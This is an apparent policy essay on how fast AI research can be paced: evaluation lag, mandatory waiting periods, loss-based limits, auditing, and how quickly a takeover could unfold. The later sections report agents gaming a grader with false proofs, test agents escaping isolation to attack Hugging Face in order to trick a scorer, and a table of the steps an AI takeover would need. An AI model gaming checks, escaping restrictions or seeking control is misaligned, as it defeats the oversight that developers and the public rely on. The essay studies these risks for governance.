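Outside evaluators may have little time to test a model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests itself, including one of open-ended research and a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR called the result a preliminary assessment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

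Turning the model into a product takes further work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, mentions building user interfaces and classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), setting up secure access through cloud companies, and dealing with lawyers and the press. The developer may also train the model on skills that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as making animated videos.

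Many of these jobs can go on at the same time, so a long list of checks doesn't necessarily cause a long delay. If the engineers need six weeks to prepare the product, an outside evaluation that takes two of those weeks doesn't delay the release unless it finds a problem.

### Who has to wait?

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that a testing period can block public release, internal use or the training of later checkpoints. Most of the work described above blocks only public release.

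Suppose (with invented figures) that a company finishes training a model on day 0, lets its staff use it from day 10 and releases it to the public on day 90. The staff take 180 days to build the next model with its help, finishing on day 190. Another 60 days of tests before the public release would delay that release to day 150, but the next model would still be ready on day 190.

If the staff also had to wait until day 90, the next model would be delayed by less than the full 80 days, because they could keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one. In 80 days with the old model, the staff would do work that takes 64 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back 16 days. The delay is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement.

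A release can also slow research by taking up staff and chips. Patel thinks this effect is substantial, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to skip the release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised safety policies that focused on tests before public release, because an AI model can be dangerous while only the developer's staff have access to it. Once they use it for research, it can also affect every later model. Pre-release tests are better suited to products such as cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

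### How far ahead are the internal models?

METR's assessment of Anthropic charts the company's public and internal models, dating each internal model by when most employees could use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the two groups day by day from late February to late September 2026. On average, the best internal model was about 5 points ahead of the best public model on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

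Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress, so five points is roughly three months. The estimate is one analyst's reading of one company's chart. The monthly average may also be higher than usual because the period it covers begins with an early version of Mythos, which was an unusually large advance.

On the other hand, AECI may understate how much better the internal models are at research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2" that the company planned to use only internally. It scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some of the general skills a public model would need. If so, a benchmark of general ability is a poor measure of how much Model 2 helps Anthropic's researchers.

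Patel expects the gap to grow. If progress gets faster, a delay of the same length will mean a larger difference in capability. A three-month lead equals 4.5 points at Mowshowitz's rate but would equal 9 if progress were twice as fast. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. He thinks the leading company will see more long-term profit in reaching superintelligence first than in selling its current models, and will worry that each release could provoke the public or the government.

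### The government's part in a release

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

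The strongest evidence for this view came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 30 days the government uses or whether it has delayed other releases.

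Giving the government 30 days of access to a model need not delay its release by 30 days, because the company can prepare the product in the meantime. It also doesn't delay research if staff already have the model. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models, by contrast, took away models customers were already using and could have cost the company revenue.

The withdrawal probably didn't halt Anthropic's development of new models for long, because the August risk report, which covers February to July, describes Model 2 as already more capable than Mythos 5. Brinton's calculation also assumes that Anthropic kept its internal lead, since counting the withdrawal raises the average gap from about 5 points to 5.4. But some researchers may have been unable to use the two withdrawn models during those 19 days, because export controls can restrict what a company shares with foreign employees as well as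 with foreign customers.

### Reviews that arrive after the next model

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover several models at once, and outsiders then review them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published a review that agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic's staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

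METR was convinced mostly by evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model, and nobody had reported that it had automated any important field of research. In this case, taking longer made the review better informed. But by May, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos for about three months. Outsiders would also have less evidence of this kind about a model used only inside the company.

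The next report took longer to review.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR's later review covers | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report | 30 |
| Late September | Last internal model in Brinton's comparison, "Model 4" | about 70 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |

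METR's finding that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold became public nearly four months after the date of those models. At 1.5 AECI points a month, Anthropic would have advanced more than 5 points by then. The company itself knew more, because the private August report that Brinsa describes expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was still below twofold.

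Part of the lag comes from the kind of threshold Anthropic uses. Cotra explains that the company's July policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Measuring that rate takes several model releases over several months, and by then the faster progress has already happened. Anthropic can also act on an expected doubling, but forecasts are easier to dispute. In early November, Anthropic acknowledged in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

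Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, but Anthropic notes that they had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence because models had also reached the ceiling of its best tests. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

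If evaluators need months to build harder tests, faster AI progress will leave the tests further behind the models. A company could wait for better tests, which would slow development, or it could continue on the basis of staff surveys and its own judgement, as Anthropic has largely done so far.

Giving outside evaluators better access might shorten the lag. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For METR's later review of automated research, Anthropic shared extensive internal data. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, so they could examine a new model as soon as staff began using it.

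Assessing a whole company instead of a single model might also help. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they were using internally. METR published the report in May, so the public still waited about two months. The companies also took part by choice. Toner and colleagues note that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures for evidence about automated AI research.

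### Can people keep up with their agents?

In September 2026, Anthropic published measures of the pace of AI development, including AI's share of the research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that this measure is partly meant to show when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for instance by choosing the direction of research. Measuring oversight matters more as agents delegate work to dozens of other agents, because a person who gave one instruction may be responsible for far more activity than they can follow. Anthropic included computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

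How long people remain a bottleneck depends partly on how much of the research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the work AI has already taken on. If choosing what to study is much harder to automate than writing code, the trend may slow before then.

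For now, AI agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and directed worked six hours for every hour a person worked. But in sessions where an employee and Claude worked back and forth, Claude was idle about 80% of the time, waiting for the employee to reply. One engineer complained of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

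If Claude never had to wait, such a session could finish in a fifth of the time, but research wouldn't necessarily go five times as fast. An employee with five sessions open may be busy all day even though each session is mostly idle, and many agents also have to wait for experiments. The 80% figure mainly shows that Anthropic has plenty of agents and is short of human attention.

This shortage gets worse as agents do more work per human hour. Suppose reviewing an hour of agent work takes five minutes. If agents do six hours of work for every human hour, review takes up half of the human's time. At 12 hours, it takes up all of it, leaving no time to think about what to try next. The five-minute figure is hypothetical, but Fortin reports that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

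Employees don't read everything. They can check a sample, have other agents do the first review, or approve fewer steps in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent are more likely than new users to let it work without approving each step. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have learned to step in when something goes wrong instead of checking everything beforehand.

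People also check less of AI agents' work on harder tasks. Among programs that use Claude through Anthropic's public interface, some form of human oversight covers 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures cover Anthropic's customers, not its researchers. If the researchers behave similarly, some of their most consequential work may get the least checking.

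Human review slows research today, but a company can reduce the delay at any time by checking less. This doesn't require more chips or a new discovery, though more mistakes may get through. Automated monitors can do some of the reviewing, but they are still imperfect. A company under pressure might accept occasional serious mistakes so that its agents can work through the night.

### Does competition shorten testing?

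A company that tests for an extra month may lose a month to its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial "race to the bottom" very real. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's related argument that a pause by one developer alone would mainly change who was in the lead. The same reasoning applies, on a smaller scale, to a developer considering a longer test.

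Developers also have a commercial reason to test. Businesses won't keep paying for an agent that deletes their files or invents its results, and a developer that releases one may have to withdraw it. Amodei adds that responsible practices help a company hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but developers plausibly compete for people who care about safety.

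These pressures work best on faults that customers or employees can see. The commentary on Anthropic's August report mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, in an area related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic noticed the gap only later. An ordinary customer would have had no reason to complain, because the product still worked. A company that tested only as much as its customers demanded could easily miss such faults.

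Internal use gets even less commercial scrutiny because it has no outside customers. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not safeguarded the models they use internally. Companies do have selfish reasons to be careful. OpenAI's two-week pause in July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, shows that an unreliable agent can delay its developer's work as well as cost it money. But companies learn such lessons after something has gone wrong, and a subtler fault, such as an agent slightly distorting the next model's training, might never cause an obvious breakdown.

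Customers, the government and the press can all punish a company for releasing a bad product, so competition is more likely to cut short the tests before internal use than the tests before public release. The tests before internal use are also the ones that could slow research. If Patel is right that companies will stop releasing their best models, customer pressure will apply to fewer and fewer of the models that do the research.

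## Could a required wait or a capability limit cap the speed?

If competition tempts companies to use new models for research too soon, a law could set a minimum delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one on 30 November 2026. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

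### A control rod for AI research

Amodei lists this "speed limit" among five principles for US legislation. In the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he notes that companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data and to speed up calculations on their chips. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without any human intervention or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He proposes a waiting period to separate that kind of development from the existing uses.

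In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The benefits of each new model would arrive after a delay, as the late neutrons did in Fermi's reactor, but this delay would be deliberate.

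Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The company also postponed its next large training run from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

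### How many rounds fit into a year?

If each new model must wait 90 days before it can help build the next one, and building takes no time, about four rounds of development fit into a year (365/90). If building takes 60 days after each wait, a round takes 150 days and only about 2.4 fit into a year.

| Required wait | Rounds a year, no building time | Rounds a year, 60 days' building |
|---|---|---|
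| None | no limit | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The middle column is the firm limit, because building doesn't always add the full 60 days. A model that has finished its wait can join a project that is nearly complete. A company could also finish new models more often than the table shows by working on several at once with older AI. The wait limits only how many times a year one model can help build a better one that then helps build the next.

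A required wait between rounds doesn't limit how much better each model is. At 2.4 rounds a year, capability rises about fivefold annually if each round doubles it, but about 270-fold if each round multiplies it by ten. Ord's theorem on minimum generation times shows that a wait that never shrank would prevent capability from growing to infinity by a fixed date, but a single round could still carry AI past a dangerous threshold.

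### When would the wait slow anything down?

At Anthropic's current pace, a 90-day wait before using each new model would delay researchers immediately. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the company has disclosed three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. If the rule had covered all three, researchers could not have started using the August model until November, when the third was arriving, and they would always have been one or two models behind.

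A required wait has little effect on researchers' productivity while successive models are similar. At the rate of capability growth Mowshowitz estimated, a 90-day wait would leave researchers with a model about 4.5 AECI points weaker than the newest. If a 16-point gain makes researchers between 1.4 and 4 times as productive, as assumed in the earlier calculation of loop strength, they would be 9% to 32% less productive with the weaker model than with the newest. If capability grew twice as fast, the same wait would make them 17% to 54% less productive.

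A fixed wait slows growth even more when rounds are short, as they would be in a fast explosion. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R during each feedback delay. If R is 1.5 and feedback takes six months, adding a three-month wait lowers the ceiling on annual growth from 2.25-fold to 1.7-fold. If AI had cut the feedback time to one month, the same wait would lower the ceiling from about 130-fold to 3.4-fold.

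Forecasts of the total delay are modest, though. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach the capabilities he fears, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by only 37 days, because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the one still waiting.

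Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Postponing one large training run by six weeks delays automation far less, because the company's other research continues and the postponement happens only once.

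Lifland's colleagues suggest instead limiting the share of a company's computing power that can go to research on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15%. The company in its example uses 64% before the cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
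| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

These estimates aren't independent, because all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. The difference between a wait and a cap is still plausible, because a cap removes chips from research on the day it starts, whereas a wait slows research more as AI does more of it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour caps but would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

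### Releasing the model before using it

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Under his proposal, a company would have to give users access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He hopes this would expose faults in the model's behaviour and alert the public and governments to what AI can do. It would also stop the leading company from keeping the most powerful systems to itself.

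One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user might find a prompt that gets past the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that keeping such a model inside the company is like keeping a dangerous dog away from the park by leaving it at home with a baby. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch this misuse, the company should not let the same model build its successor, where it could corrupt the training data or leave itself a way out of its restricted environment.

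Patel is right that building a successor may be the riskier use, but the two uses need partly different safeguards. Public release exposes a model to malicious strangers, while a company can choose which employees give it instructions. A model that is easy to trick might therefore be unsafe to release but still fairly safe for a small, trusted team to use. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the amendment convincing overall but doubts that three uneventful months of public use would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for self-improvement. Customers asking for help with slides or shopping lists would give the model few opportunities to tamper with a training run.

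The amendment could also lengthen the delay well beyond 90 days. If Mythos had still reached the public in June 2026 under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used it for research until September. That would have given Anthropic a strong reason to hurry, which might have sped up the dull work of preparing a product but might also have tempted the company to skimp on safeguards.

Rivals could use the new model for their own AI research while its developer was still waiting, so Patel suggests that the public version might refuse that work. Rivals could also distil the model, which means training their own models on its answers, even if it refused to do AI research.

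### What counts as a new model?

Amodei's proposal covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to stay just below that threshold. Suppose (with invented figures) that the threshold is three AECI points and the company improves its model by one point every three weeks. If a regulator compares each update only with the one before, no update has to wait. annawang prevents this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so the third update would trigger the rule.

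The rule must also define when the wait starts. In annawang's version, the wait begins when the company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. A changed model would need a new fingerprint, but a company could fingerprint a copy every week and begin using each one after its wait. Small improvements would then arrive regularly, each still delayed by the full wait, so splitting progress into many small updates wouldn't defeat the rule.

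The older model is harder to regulate because a company can give it a better harness, run more copies or let it think for longer without changing its weights. A rule could address this by limiting the capability of the whole system instead of the age of the model. elifland and romeo mention a version that would let a company use only AI no more capable than what it had some months earlier. Regulators would then have to measure capability each time a harness changed.

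Blocking training as well as internal use would slow progress more, but annawang advises against it. Companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a one-year ban on training would leave a threefold gain for the first model trained afterward. Such a rule would naturally lead to fewer, larger jumps, and testers would face a less familiar system each time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that stored-up progress leads to a later surge only if a restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up. A rule that kept only the newest model out of research would store up less progress, because its sudden end would only give researchers models a few months newer.

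### A limit on how well a model predicts

A capability limit would directly restrict how much AI could improve at each step, which a waiting period does not. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would agree not to exceed each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and looks at the probability p that the model assigned to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of

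−ln(p)

so better predictions give a lower loss. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 25% every time, the loss is 1.39. At 50% it is 0.69. Perplexity, the measure in the title of Pachocki's article, is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these examples. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

Loss has a big advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit because it also reflects better methods. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute threshold set at that level would have missed them. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point, but is not sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

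Loss is also falling quickly enough for limits to matter. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and at that rate a drop of this size would take about 15 months. At the rate since then, about 0.156 a year, it would take about two months.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a way to set a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives his examples.

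| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points above GPT-4o, a gap of more than a year's progress at Anthropic's recent rate. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) anticipated this weakness, warning that AI laws relied too heavily on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

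Kaplan also objects that companies could change the figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica adds that companies could spend the time before the next limit finding better ways to train. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare companies only by how fast their figures fall.

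Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But different measures can show different rates of progress. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that OpenAI's model loss has broken its earlier trend while two capability indexes have not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models turn longer output into better answers. Until the gap is explained, a limit on loss could stop a company long before or long after a limit on capability would.

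Someone also has to judge when companies have met the condition for moving past such a limit. A company in a hurry can declare that it has passed if the standard for monitoring is vague. But if the standard is strict and nobody knows how to meet it, the limit becomes a pause, which would cap the speed far more firmly than a required wait.

### Checking that companies comply

A company could claim to obey a waiting period while running the new model on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a simple delay to internal use requires audited accounts of how a company uses its chips. Auditors would need to see how much computing power went to research, safety work and customers, and which models were running.

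Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic auditing method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. That might be accurate enough to enforce a cap on compute, but 6% of a large company's chips could still run many copies of a forbidden model.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as improving capabilities. Under Amodei's wait, a company could still use the new model for safety research, and the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a better way to find errors in an agent's reasoning might make the agent safer and more capable.

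### The bills, and the charge of regulatory capture

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development, but didn't specify how fast it should go.

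Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If "release" means only public release, the requirement would delay customers' access more than research.

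The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a speed limit. Under it, the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and its evaluators would work inside the companies. But most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive before then, during 2027.

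California could move sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a state bill, introduced on 8 December, that would take effect on 1 April 2027. It combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period that runs from the last change to a model's numbers. During the wait, the developer could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill covers only companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. (The AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors.)

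David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge has some merit, because a rich company could more easily afford audits and resident evaluators. But the waiting period would mostly burden the leader, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and gives everyone else time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports two policies that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have followed the rules.

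### Developers in other countries

A US law wouldn't bind developers in China. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so a rule that delayed US companies by four months might use up much of their lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

Chinese companies might not be able to overtake American ones that slowed down. Lifland and colleagues argue in their August proposals that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer good algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. US companies can therefore run more automated researchers and experiments, and this advantage grows as AI does more of the research. It would shrink if export controls on chips failed,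 or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Amodei supports three bills to tighten those controls.

These arguments suggest that a wait of a few months would be tolerable, but they don't justify a delay of many years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that the US lead is far too small for that, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. Amodei also wants an agreement with China, but he appears to think that the United States can make the risks very small largely through its own rules. A 90-day wait makes much more sense on Amodei's view than on Lifland's, because it gives evaluators time to examine each model but gives safety researchers only a few extra months in total.

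## Could an AI takeover outrun the people who would have to stop it?

A waiting period gives people more time before any AI is capable of taking control. The time available to stop an attempt is a separate question, because a takeover could be much faster or slower than the progress that made it possible.

Suppose automated researchers produce a superhuman AI in three months, but it runs in one isolated data centre, has no money and depends on people for electricity. It might need years to gain control of anything outside the data centre. Now suppose instead that AI improves slowly for 20 years, while companies and governments let it run more and more of their banks, power grids and weapons. If the AI systems then acted together against their owners, they could take over in a day. Similarly, military officers may spend decades reaching their positions and then seize power overnight in a coup.

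Mowshowitz distinguishes three moments: when an AI with particular abilities arrives, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and when AI is visibly in charge. People would have to act before the point of no return, which could pass long before anyone noticed a takeover.

### What would an AI need?

In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano added that Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

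The table lists what an AI would probably need to get that far. The division into fast and slow steps is a rough judgement.

| Need | What an AI could do at computer speed | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to computers | Find weaknesses and copy itself to other machines | Reach systems that are offline or need a person's approval |
| Money and chips | Move money and rent computing power | Build data centres and power stations |
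| People's cooperation | Send millions of persuasive messages | Earn trust, win elections, get allies into important jobs |
| Physical force | Give orders to machines that software already controls | Build robots, weapons or factories |
| Lasting control | Watch for opponents | Keep the electricity and chip supply going |

Most of the fast steps use things that already exist, while most of the slow ones involve building something or persuading people. A real AI would have to wait for deliveries, construction and other people, whereas the idealised optimiser of early theory could ignore much of the last column.

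The speed of a takeover therefore depends heavily on how much people have already connected to AI. If an army's drones take orders over a network, an AI that got into the network could take control of a force within minutes, when building one would take years. Slow adoption gives some protection, even if capabilities are rising quickly inside a laboratory.

### Stopping a crash in five seconds

To stop a takeover, people would have to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. On 6 May 2010, US financial markets moved too fast for people to do this. According to the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the price of the main stock-index future fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, as automated traders sold to each other and buyers withdrew. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then halted trading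 in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The two regulators published their explanation almost five months later. The exchange could halt trading without it because the exchange had already decided which market conditions would trigger a pause. But the halt covered only futures, and some shares kept falling for several minutes. Regulators later added automatic halts for individual shares too.

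An automatic halt on AI agents could work in a similar way, but the market was an easier case. A false alarm would have stopped trading for only five seconds, whereas a company might lose days of research if it shut down all its agents. The automated traders also weren't trying to defeat the halt. And exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody could undo a successful takeover.

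### Thirty-four false proofs in 27 minutes

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, describes a failure among AI agents that happened faster than people could handle. Clark (2026) summarises the experiment in *Import AI 472*. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a message board, write to each other and read every successful solution in a shared library.

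The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to make the automatic grader accept a false proof. Others learned the trick from the library and from messages, and 27 minutes later the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14 agents cheated, and 62 never learned what was happening. Of the 14, nine simply used the trick, and five hesitated but gave in when they saw cheats taking the problems they were working on. The other 24 agents refused and objected, and several of them sent the organisers technical reports with suggested fixes. But according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), people read the complaints only after it was all over. The agents themselves had no way to remove a false proof or penalise a cheat.

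The contest collapsed because one discovery spread among the agents, not because they became more capable. They all ran the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, throughout. Their pace only about doubled, from one problem about every 92 seconds to one every 48 seconds with cheating. A person watching the total might not have been alarmed, even though the remaining problems should have been harder.

This was one run of an artificial contest, so we can't tell from it how often agents would behave this way. But it does show that an early warning is useless if nobody with the power to act receives it in time. Two dozen agents noticed the problem before the contest was beyond saving. If the researchers had let a few complaints freeze the contest automatically, the honest agents might have protected it.

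### Eleven days unnoticed

A security incident in July 2026 lasted much longer, and people were still slow to respond. OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This was the security breach that led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks.

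The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates for Hugging Face's systems also appear in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on an improvised message board | Nothing |
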